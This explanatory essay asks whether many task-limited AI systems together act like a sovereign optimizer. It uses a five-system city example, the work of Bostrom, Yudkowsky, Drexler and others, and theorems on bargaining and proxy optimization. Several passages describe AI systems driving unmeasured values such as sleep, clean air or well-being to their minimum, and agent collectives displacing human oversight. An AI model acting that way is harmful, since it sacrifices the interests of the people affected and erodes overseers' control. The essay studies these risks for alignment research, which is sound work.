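# Do many task-limited AI systems add up to an unbounded optimizer of the world?

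## What does a sovereign AI need to know about values that a task-limited AI does not?

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want, distinguish task-limited AI from sovereign AI. A task-limited AI does a job, such as translating a contract, that it can finish with bounded effort, in a bounded time and domain. A sovereign AI acts on its own authority, pursuing long-term goals without waiting for orders. A translation system can work well with rather little of human morality built into it, while a system that steers the world has to respect nearly everything people care about. Building only task-limited systems therefore seems to avoid the harder problem of building in nearly all human values, though it is disputed whether this holds at the scale of an advanced economy. Such an economy would use a great many of these systems, and together they might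 make most of the decisions a sovereign AI would have made.

Suppose five separate AI systems in a city do work that officials and firms used to do. Each system has its own specification, which defines its job and what counts as doing it well, whether someone wrote it down or the system learned it from examples. One system sets next month's rents for the large landlords, and its specification covers revenue and empty flats. Another routes each day's freight and is measured on delivery time and fuel. A third buys tomorrow's electricity and is measured on price and reliability. A fourth draws up a shortlist whenever an employer has a vacancy, and its measures are a recruit's likely performance and length of stay. A fifth selects each reader's morning news and is measured on whether people read to the end. Every job ends, and a new order starts the next one.

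A family lives beside the ring road, and the freight system sends lorries down their street at night, when it is empty. The rent system has raised rents near the offices, so they cannot move closer to work, and the hiring system marks down applicants with long commutes because such people tend to leave sooner. The power system buys from the cheap plant upwind, which pollutes their air. Few readers finish articles about freight, so the news system rarely shows any. All five systems have done their jobs well, but none of their specifications mentions sleep, clean air or the wish to live near one's parents. Each of these is a value gap, meaning something people care about that a system's actions affect but its specification leaves out. Anyone designing a single AI to run the whole city would see at once that it had to take account of sleep, but the designers of the freight system had much less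 reason to think about it.

### Genies and sovereigns

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* sorts very capable AI into "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group guide to the book, describes them. An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool has no goal-directed behaviour, like ordinary software. The genie is the powerful version of a task-limited AI. A sovereign need not be powerful, since an AI that held an office job and managed itself would count as one.

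Bostrom saw little difference between a genie and a sovereign. A genie worth having would follow the intention behind a command, and a genie good enough at that could predict most commands before anyone gave them. A sovereign whose goal was to do whatever its makers would have ordered would behave the same way. The types differ mainly in the safety precautions they allow, but Bostrom still rated the need to understand human interests as lowest for oracles, higher for genies and highest for sovereigns. According to *Superintelligence 15*, the need differs because a machine has to direct itself less when people direct it more, and either the user or the machine has to care about the goal.

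AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the genie into the idea of a task-based artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any task people routinely do. The entry *Task-directed AGI* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that holds much of his writing on alignment, defines it as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. "Paint this car pink" is such an order, but "make as much money as possible" is not, because more effort always gets more money.

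A task-limited AI should need less knowledge of values. It can ask its user about an ambiguous order, if it notices the ambiguity. Its tasks end, and they are confined to a limited region of space and time. Its designers can limit its abilities to what the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. One task may also be easier to describe safely than everything worth wanting. Conveying "cure cancer" to a machine so that it neither kills the patients nor does other damage is difficult, but probably simpler than conveying all of value. The entry describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

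Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* discusses how much designers must still specify for a task-limited AI. Its example is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. The AI must not paint everything pink to be sure of including every car, choose poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or leave self-copying robots running after the last car is dry. Listing all such harms in advance would require specifying a large part of morality, so the hope is that simpler concepts will be enough. Whether a side effect is *bad* depends on everything people care about, but whether it is *large* may not, so an AI that avoids large effects, or checks them with its user first, would also avoid the large bad ones. An AI that has seen twenty good burritos could stay safe by making the next one very similar, without ever having been shown a poisoned one. An AI that stops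 when the job is done well enough will not search for ways around these rules. All of this is unfinished research, and the simpler concepts can also fail, since an AI could keep change small by freezing the world in place.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* seems to imply that a task-limited AI needs to know as much about values as a sovereign does. It describes an "Outcome Pump", a device that brings about whatever its user specifies by any physically possible route. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every repair to the wish depends on something else the user values, such as her health, her peace of mind or the life of the family dog, and the essay concludes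 that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A task-limited genie can avoid this problem only if its search is more restricted than the Pump's, which is the purpose of limiting its impact and effort. In a discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano beneath the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky put the probability that a sovereign is much harder to build than a task-limited AI at over 50%, but allowed that nearly all the difficulty might be common to both.

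Yudkowsky added a note to the essay in 2024 to clarify that it is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, and hence about what a superintelligence would have to *want*. The essay does not claim that such a machine would fail to understand or predict human values. Similarly, the city's rent system might contain a language model that can explain very well why people like to live near their parents, but the system would still set the same rents because its specification gives that wish no weight.

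In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano draws a related contrast between two aims for systems that learn what people want. An ambitious learner acquires its user's preferences over very long-term outcomes; if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. A narrow learner learns immediate goals, such as that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday and does not want to inconvenience anyone. Christiano doubts that narrow learning is enough in the long run, when people will want plans much better than any they could make themselves. The defence of narrow learning is that "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" is also a fairly clear goal. A narrow learner could use all its abilities to pursue it, and people who stay in control can work out their deeper values later.

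### Value completeness

A sovereign AI needs to represent everything people care about that its actions could affect, either in the system itself or in a procedure it follows. This requirement may be called value completeness, and it grows with the system's reach. A calculator affects so little that it meets the requirement trivially, while a system that can act anywhere on the planet has to cover nearly everything people care about.

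A finished list is unlikely to give a sovereign AI all the values it needs. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, which includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness and 25 other items, and is still incomplete. Yudkowsky proposes a procedure instead, called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as the AI could, and understood themselves perfectly. It would then act on whatever most of them would agree on. The entry gives the small-scale example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would want it if they could see the shelf. Where extrapolated wishes fail to agree,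 as they might over pizza toppings, the AI would leave people to choose for themselves.

A sovereign could thus be value complete from the start without anyone having written down what people value. It would need the right method of finding out, and that method involves many value judgements, since even "know more" needs a precise definition when applied to a human mind. Arbital describes this approach as far too hard for a first attempt and recommends that the first AGI be a task-based one.

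### The composition argument

The composite consists of many task-limited AI systems, the links between them and the people around them. According to the composition argument, the composite needs the same knowledge of values as a sovereign AI. The argument has four premises.

1. Bounded systems come to make most consequential decisions.
2. Their joint effect is open-ended optimization: together they push the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, and keep pushing when something disturbs them.
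3. Values missing from the specifications are missing from the whole, which sacrifices them.
4. Nothing outside the systems supplies the missing values.

The composite therefore needs values as complete as a sovereign AI's. In the city, setting each month's rents is a bounded job, but the orders continue as long as there are landlords. A freight system that considers only time and fuel will sacrifice any amount of a stranger's sleep to save one minute, and if no resident or official objects and no price discourages it, the loss remains. This argument combines the work of several authors. None of those discussed below states it in this form, and some accept one premise but reject the next.

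People with opposing views support the first premise. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that bounded AI services, including the service of developing new services, could come to cover nearly every task. At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent gathers a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend and an orchestrating agent writes the report. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms have a motive to hand decisions over to AI because those that insist on close human oversight will lose ground to those that don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume unhindered technological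 progress, which it considers unlikely because technology develops inside a society that acts on it. Bostrom doubted that special-purpose software could cover the tasks of a modern economy, because they are too many and change too quickly. Drexler expects people to keep making strategic choices even if AI services cover nearly every task.

Fewer people support the second premise. Tomašev and colleagues come close to it when they compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can have aims distinct from those of their members. Drexler denies that it holds in general, because agents that compete with and criticize one another need not add up to a single maximizer, though he regards the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour as a real concern. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and institutions following local incentives can do the damage without a unified agent.

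The third premise goes back to the Outcome Pump, a device that can destroy anything the wish leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to whole societies, which they say can drift away from human interests even while every AI follows its local specification. They quote Christiano's 2019 warning that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. An example of Yudkowsky's from the discussion on Arbital shows most clearly how small omissions might add up. Suppose a system predicts its user's orders instead of asking for them, and the user would say some important thing about once in a hundred rounds. The best prediction for any single round leaves it out, but leaving it out of all hundred is a catastrophe. Christiano argues in that discussion that mispredicting people mostly makes a system do things they don't quite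 want for a while, which is regrettable and much like any other error. Drexler goes further against the premise and argues that stronger optimization can *reduce* unwanted effects, so long as the task is bounded and the system's objective penalizes resource use and unintended effects on people.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which Kulveit and colleagues assert as a forecast. People now keep the economy and the state roughly in line with their interests by voting and buying things, and also, less visibly, because both depend on their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI takes over the work, people lose their wages, and firms lose much of the spending that made them attend to what people want. Christiano defends narrow learning, but he says in the Arbital discussion that a genie that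 needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision "will rapidly become impractical". According to the entry, commanding such systems may also tempt the people who give the orders.

Drexler argues that building an application anyone would want requires human guidance. He also argues that competition gives people little reason to surrender strategic decisions to AI, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate the advice they get. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect the main human role in an economy of agents to be "orchestration and verification". But they also describe a less comfortable arrangement, in which the collective of agents sets the objectives and hires people only for narrow jobs it cannot do itself.

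Kulveit and colleagues accept more of the argument than anyone else cited here, but they do not draw its conclusion. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to maintain human values and agency within a system of many people, institutions and machines. They do not ask that any part of that system, or the whole of it, contain a complete account of what people value.

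## When do many bounded systems amount to one optimizer?

The composition argument begins with a forecast that bounded systems will come to make most consequential decisions. Bostrom doubts that special-purpose software could keep up with so many tasks. Drexler, who calls his model comprehensive AI services, answers that writing the software is a task like any other. If a hospital wanted a system to schedule its operating theatres, it would order one from a development service, which would design, train and test it. The scheduling system would not need to improve itself, because the development service would improve it and would in turn be improved by other development services, a regress Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

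No step in the loop has to be open-ended. A development service receives a description of a task, a fixed amount of computing power and a deadline. Drexler argues that filling such an order doesn't require acting on the wider world, even when the task is to design a system that designs other AI systems. He equates the "comprehensive" in the model's name with the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Together, the services could do whatever an AGI could do, and one of them could coordinate the others behind a single interface. They could also build a dangerous AGI for a customer who ordered one.

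Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar economy that arises from prices. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialised agents and for software that routes work among them. They call such a network a "patchwork AGI" if it has general intelligence that its members lack. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could write alone. How soon a patchwork could cover much of the economy depends on what it costs to connect agents and to substitute them for staff. Shared communication protocols lower that cost. If it falls close to zero, the network could grow more complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

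In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo doubts that difficult work divides neatly among separate services. While writing the comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression drew on wide background knowledge and kept changing, and he could not see how to split the work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. He also expects systems that learn their own internal division of labour to outperform systems made of parts that people can understand. He is still sympathetic to the claim that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. General-purpose language models have since made the issue less pressing, because one model can translate, summarize and write code, and developers can specialize it with instructions or some further training.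 An economy could then contain many task-limited systems that are copies of a few models.

A patchwork AGI could emerge slowly, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrating agent, and people might not notice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, in enough different areas to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that the best groups can do, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. These signs show what a network can do, but a very capable network might still be working on many unrelated orders, and would then satisfy the argument's first premise but not its second.

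### Optimizing systems and group agents

The second premise is that the joint effect of the systems is open-ended optimization, in a sense close to the one the researcher Alex Flint defines in *The ground of optimization*. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way. He imagines a building crew in a closed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone took down a wall at night, the crew would rebuild it in the morning, and the chamber would still end up with the planned house in it. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if someone shifts one of them a few inches, they come to rest in a different arrangement.

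The definition applies to a whole system and does not require any part to be in charge. A tree can regrow from its stump, but no part of it optimizes the rest. Flint also counts a person trying to make money, together with the entire economy, as one optimizing system. The person would earn nothing without a liver, but Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the optimizer. By the same reasoning, a city could be an optimizing system even if no AI system in it was optimizing the city.

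A ball in a valley also meets the definition, since it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, so an optimizing system need not be alarming. Much depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can overcome. A fence would stop the ball unless a robot came along to lift it over. It also matters whether anyone can change the target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball uphill instead, whereas giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

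A group agent has to meet stricter conditions. Christian List sets these out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, building on earlier work with his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings to bring about what it wants, guided by its picture of how things are. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. Pedestrians on a street do not, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. A collective counts as an agent if we have to ascribe beliefs and goals to it to explain what it does, even though its members may disagree a great deal.

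A group does not get coherent beliefs just by voting on each question. *Paradoxes*, an introduction to the theory of judgment aggregation, explains why with an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges have to decide a breach-of-contract case. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
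|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority holds inconsistent views: that the contract forbade the action, that the defendant did it, and that the defendant is not liable. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. The court can escape it by voting only on liability, which clears the defendant, or by voting only on the two grounds and deducing liability from them, which makes the defendant liable although two of the three judges think otherwise. Three AI agents voting on whether an invoice is genuine, whether the goods arrived and whether to pay could face the same problem. To act on consistent beliefs, a group therefore needs a procedure for forming them, and it may end up with a view that most of its members reject. This is one reason to say that the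 view belongs to the group.

### Thermostats, a market and a city

Suppose a well-insulated room has two thermostats. One controls a heater and is set to 22°C, the other controls a cooler and is set to 18°C, and each works harder the further the room is from its setting. If the two machines are equally strong, the room settles at 20°C and returns to 20°C after someone opens a window for a minute. Both machines run all the time, which wastes a lot of electricity. The room is an optimizing system with a different target from either thermostat's. Each thermostat meets List's three conditions in a minimal way, with a reading, a setting and a machine to control. The room does not meet them, because nothing in it represents 20°C as the temperature to aim for, and physics explains the result without attributing desires to the room.

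Suppose frost ruins half the orange crop. The price rises, some buyers switch to apples, and growers elsewhere send more oranges, until supply again matches demand. Matching supply to demand is a fairly loose target, since it leaves open which goods people buy. If people lose their taste for oranges, nothing in the market restores the old level of sales. A market is also a poor candidate for a group agent. Its prices carry information about scarcity, which might count as representing how things are, but nothing in it represents a goal of the market as a whole. Economists explain a firm's behavior by its pursuit of profit, but they explain a market's behavior by the choices of everyone in it.

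*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for groups of AI agents, based on whether each agent has an objective it could pursue against the others. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that exist only to write a piece of software form a single unit. Agents that each seek a profit in a market do not, even if they all have the same goal, because each would pursue its own profit at the expense of the market as a whole. On this view, ten competing teams that sell financial reports are not a single unit, although the agents that produce each report are.

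The city with its five AI systems falls somewhere in between, because it is an optimizing system only in the dimensions that the specifications cover. If the council closes the family's street to lorries, the freight system sends them down the next street and delivery times recover. If tenants move out in protest, the rent system lowers rents until the flats fill up and then raises rents again. Each system restores its own measures, so the city keeps returning to quick deliveries, full flats and cheap electricity, a narrow set of the conditions it could be in. None of the specifications mentions playgrounds, so if the council shuts one, none of the five systems does anything to bring it back.

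The city is not a group agent. The freight system may plan for a year in which workers move to the suburbs while the rent system forecasts that they will return to the centre, and no procedure reconciles the two forecasts. There is also no single place where anyone could give the city a new goal, so it resembles the tree more than the robot.

### How finite jobs become endless work

Every job in the city ends, so the simplest explanation for the continued pushing is that the jobs are renewed. Flint describes a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1, calculates which direction reduces the error, takes a small step that way, to 1.004, and repeats. Each step is a tiny job that doesn't take later steps into account, but the program still reaches the right answer even if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. Setting one month's rents is a step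 of this kind.

If the rent system's specification covers only next month, renewal alone gives it no reason to lose money this year in order to dominate the neighbourhood in ten years. But if landlords compare results over five years when they decide which systems to renew, the systems that survive will be those whose monthly choices pay off over five years, whether or not anyone designed them to plan that far ahead. Drexler allows for this when he says that there is no bright line between maximizing utility rationally and "reactive behaviors shaped by blind evolution".

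Tasks also create further tasks. The agent in charge of the financial report hands out several jobs, and the agents that receive them may delegate to others. Suppose each job leads on average to *m* new ones. If *m* is less than 1, one order leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − *m*) jobs, counting the first. That is 10 jobs when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when *m* is 0.99. Once *m* reaches 1, the expected number has no limit, although each job is still finite. A customer can prevent this by setting one shared budget for all the subtasks. Drexler's idea of giving systems objectives that penalize resource use would also help limit the number of jobs. A budget is less effective for a service that earns money, such as one that finds new customers, because the customers it finds can pay for the next search.

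An open-ended order may also come from the top of a company. Ngo expects companies to take people out of the loop to become more efficient. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes the decisions, and it might well be given a goal like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

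Ngo also worries about what he calls an overseer, a service that combines other services to carry out new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world and would probably have to run for arbitrarily long periods, since complex plans take time to implement and monitor. This makes it much harder to keep bounded than a translation system. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether an overseer built that way could compete with a unified one.

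### Drexler's case against a single agent

Even an endless stream of work need not serve a single goal. Drexler calls the case for regarding a system of capable AI agents as one agent "extraordinarily weak". Part of that case rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Drexler points out that these conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does a system that acts only once, since it has no opportunity to contradict itself. A translation system is a fixed function from one text to another, and it can draw on any amount of knowledge without having preferences about what happens after the translation.

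There is also no standard way to combine the utilities of several systems into a utility for the whole, because utility has no natural unit. If the designers of the freight system multiplied all its scores by ten, the system would make the same choices as before, but freight would count ten times as much in a sum of the systems' utilities.

Rational agents can also reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. Suppose the city's lorries are electric. Each evening the freight system charges them either in turns or all at once, and the power system buys either firm supply, which is certain to arrive, or cheap supply, which sometimes falls short. The table gives the freight system's score first and the power system's second.

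| | Firm supply | Cheap supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries charge in turns | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Lorries charge all at once | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever the other system does, the freight system scores two points more if the lorries charge all at once, and the power system scores two points more with cheap supply. They therefore end up with three points each when they could have had six each. A single agent in charge of both would never choose this outcome, however it weighed freight against power.

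Drexler adds that people who use AI services, unlike people who face a single agent, can consult competing services or have one propose a plan and another criticize it. Treating the services as one agent assumes that clients cannot do this. Clients benefit from the services' failure to cooperate. Some services could not conspire in any case, because a fixed function cannot negotiate or adjust its behaviour to another system's purpose.

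Drexler thinks connected services might still develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, which would at least let researchers learn about them from experience. He asks for studies of how to design stable and transparent services, and of agents, which could help designers understand what unintended agent-like behaviour would look like. He sees an especially difficult problem in the possibility that people will deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

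### What efficient bargains do

The freight and power systems would both gain from a binding agreement, and a mathematical result describes the outcomes of such agreements. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no alternative would raise one party's score without lowering another's. If the attainable outcomes form a convex set, then every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' scores, with nonnegative weights. *A fungibility theorem* uses this result to argue that someone with several values should maximize a weighted sum of them. The result also applies to several systems with one utility function each.

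A set of outcomes is convex if it contains every mixture of its outcomes. The two systems can produce mixtures by drawing lots each evening, or by alternating. The proof can be shown on a graph with the freight system's score on one axis and the power system's on the other. No attainable point lies both above and to the right of an efficient outcome. The attainable points and the points better for both systems therefore form two convex regions that do not overlap, and a straight line through the efficient outcome can separate them. The slope of this line gives the weights, and no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than the points on the line. *proof of fungibility theorem* gives this proof for any finite number of values. It also notes that the theorem does not guarantee that an efficient outcome exists, though one does if the set of outcomes is closed and bounded.

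Suppose the two systems agree on charging in turns and firm supply, for six points each. If both systems' points count equally, the total is 12, compared with 9 for either lopsided outcome and 6 for no agreement. But the freight system may be able to negotiate better terms. The lorries might then charge in turns on one evening and all at once on the next, with firm supply throughout, so that the freight system averages 7 points and the power system 3.5. Both still do better than without an agreement. This outcome is also efficient, and a single agent could have chosen it if it valued one point for freight as much as two and a half for power.

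The result can fail when the parties cannot randomize between outcomes. If the only outcomes were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), then (4, 4) would be efficient, but for any choice of weights, one of the other two would have a higher weighted sum. If the parties could toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each would expect five points, and (4, 4) would no longer be efficient.

In practice, bargains will often fall a little short of efficiency, but the same geometric argument applies. Suppose no attainable outcome would give both systems more than *e* extra points. Then there are weights adding up to 1 for which the bargain comes within *e* of the highest attainable weighted sum. The shortfall is 3 when the two systems act separately and 0.5 if they reach an imperfect agreement worth 5.5 points each. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves a similar result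 about rules for combining a group's preferences into one utility function. If the function violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a certain amount, its distance from a weighted sum is at most half that amount. This theorem is about representing preferences, so it supports the point about bargains only by analogy.

A series of efficient bargains does not necessarily amount to one maximizer. Suppose the power system has the stronger bargaining position in the following fortnight and the averages are reversed, with 3.5 points for freight and 7 for power. Each system's two fortnightly averages then add up to 10.5. If they had agreed on six points each both times, each would have had 12. Each bargain was efficient on its own, but both systems lost points because the weights changed from one bargain to the next. They could avoid the loss by bargaining over the whole series at once and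 using the same weights throughout, as a single maximizer would.

The weights may still have to change if the parties have different beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, discuss the economist John Harsanyi's theorem as it applies to an agent acting for several people. If those people start with the same probabilities, an efficient policy for the agent maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that this does not hold when the people start with different probabilities. For example, the freight system might forecast a mild winter and the power system a hard one. A deal that gives freight more weight in a mild winter and power more weight in a hard one is better than fixed weights according to both forecasts. The pair would then act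 like a maximizer whose priorities shift with the weather.

This is consistent with Drexler's view. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't determine what they should be, so there is still no canonical sum. It also applies only where systems reach efficient outcomes, and Drexler denies that they must. A collection of bounded systems therefore resembles a single maximizer more closely the more efficiently its members bargain, both within each decision and across decisions. The city without any bargaining is already an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because each of its five systems defends its own measures. Bargaining would remove the waste that distinguishes the city from one agent with five aims.

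AI agents may bargain well. They can exchange information much faster than people, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, they may be copies of the same model, and a coordinating agent can deal directly with every member of a group. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers parties who could build one machine to act for all of them. They are more likely to cooperate when a bargain is easier to reach, and if they can't agree, they may instead use separate machines that compete.

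People could also deliberately keep bargaining inefficient, by using fixed functions that cannot negotiate or by assigning some services to criticize others. A shop that plays two delivery companies' systems off against each other gets a low price only as long as those systems have not reached a deal. Once they do, they maximize a weighted sum of their own scores, and the shop's interests count only if the shop is a party to the deal or one of the systems already gives them weight. But preventing bargaining also has a downside. In the lorry example, it leaves the freight and power systems with three points each instead of six.

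## Do the gaps in value knowledge add up or cancel out?

The third premise of the composition argument is that values missing from the specifications are also missing from the whole, so the whole sacrifices them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when this happens for a single system. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot can change them. The robot maximizes a proxy, an objective that covers only some of the attributes. The person always prefers more of any attribute, but all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

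Their example is a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The site's true value is the sum of all four attributes, and the resource limit caps the sum of their squares at 100.

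Suppose every floor is zero, and the site starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows what happens as the algorithm moves resources towards the two attributes in its proxy.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
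| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers get what they want, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. Once the true value peaks, it falls while the proxy keeps rising, and the site ends up worse than it began.

By the theorem, if the optimization settles, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Suppose it had settled while well-being was still above zero. Cutting well-being slightly would free resources that could raise revenue, and therefore the proxy, so the optimization could not have settled. This argument holds even if the algorithm isn't hostile to well-being and can't detect it.

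An omitted attribute can fall to its minimum without causing a disaster. A freight system that ignores the colour of its lorries will at worst make them ugly, but a system that ignores people's sleep can do much more harm. A second theorem shows that optimizing an incomplete proxy will bring a person's utility down to any given level, however low, or below it if two conditions hold. First, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the second condition requires the feasible states above any given level of utility to form a compact set. This is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes harder and harder to increase.

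### What would protect the omitted values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that several remedies work in their model, assuming diminishing returns. In one, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But this remedy could not improve the website in the table, where revenue and engagement are already as high as they can go without taking resources from diversity or well-being.

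Another remedy is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot can waste resources, because it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. In that case, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can do better by updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. At the start, a small amount of extra resources adds seven times as much value through revenue as through diversity, so the designers should put revenue and engagement in the proxy. They should stop the algorithm when all four attributes are near 5. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it.

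Combining the two remedies makes the process converge to the best possible state. The robot leaves omitted attributes alone, and at each step the person picks the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, so that resources move from the least important to the most important. No proxy has to be complete, but the person has to know how much every attribute currently matters, and the robot has to recognize everything it should leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the robot's task to be hard when the list of attributes is long and unknown.

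### When nothing is left out

Including every value in the specification might not be enough either, because a proxy can respond to every attribute but weigh them in a simpler way than people do. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses when maximizing everyday proxies, such as test scores for education and GDP for welfare, does harm. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth criticizes the earlier model for considering only proxies that leave attributes out.

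Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy of this kind can reward more of every attribute and still lead to an outcome people would hate. Such a proxy exists for every hated outcome on the frontier of what is possible, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. A restaurant's AI that is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely. On the website, a proxy that includes all four attributes but counts revenue ten times as much as each of the others would end with revenue at 9.9 and the rest at 1.0. The true value would be only 12.8, lower than when two attributes were left out. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows that bad proxies exist but does not show how likely training is to produce one.

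*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that making a fixed objective defined by outcomes safe for a very capable system would take an impractically large number of bits of information about people's preferences. Its example is an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the AI acted at random, it would probably do little harm, because even getting a software change accepted takes some skill. A superintelligent version that maximized a score based on outages and test results would be far more dangerous. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

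That result supports building task-limited AI, but it is about one agent. In an economy with many agents, the limit would have to apply to what they can do together. Adding agents also doesn't necessarily add information about values, since a thousand copies of one specification contain no more than a single copy does.

### From one system to many

If specifications differ, one may include what another leaves out. A simple calculation, which is not part of any of these models, illustrates how much this could help. Suppose people value ten things and each system's specification includes three of them, chosen at random. With five systems, the chance that all of them leave out a given value is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the chance that all of them include it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

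| Number of systems | Chance that none includes a given value | Chance that all include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 1 in 29 billion |

Whether the gaps shrink or grow as systems multiply depends on whether one system is enough to protect a value or every system has to protect it. Suppose the freight system needs permits for night driving, and the system that issues them has sleep in its specification. That one system can protect everyone's sleep. If any system with a value in its specification could protect that value for everyone, twenty systems would almost certainly cover all ten values. But a single factory can poison a river if its system's specification omits clean water, whatever the other systems do, and with twenty factories, at least one specification will almost certainly omit it.

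In intermediate cases, a value gets protection in proportion to the share of systems that include it. That share averages 30%, regardless of the number of systems. Its standard deviation is about 20 percentage points with five systems but only about one point with 2,000, so with 2,000 systems every value gets nearly the same protection. Adding systems therefore makes the result depend less on chance, but it brings the result closer to what people want only if the ten values matter about equally.

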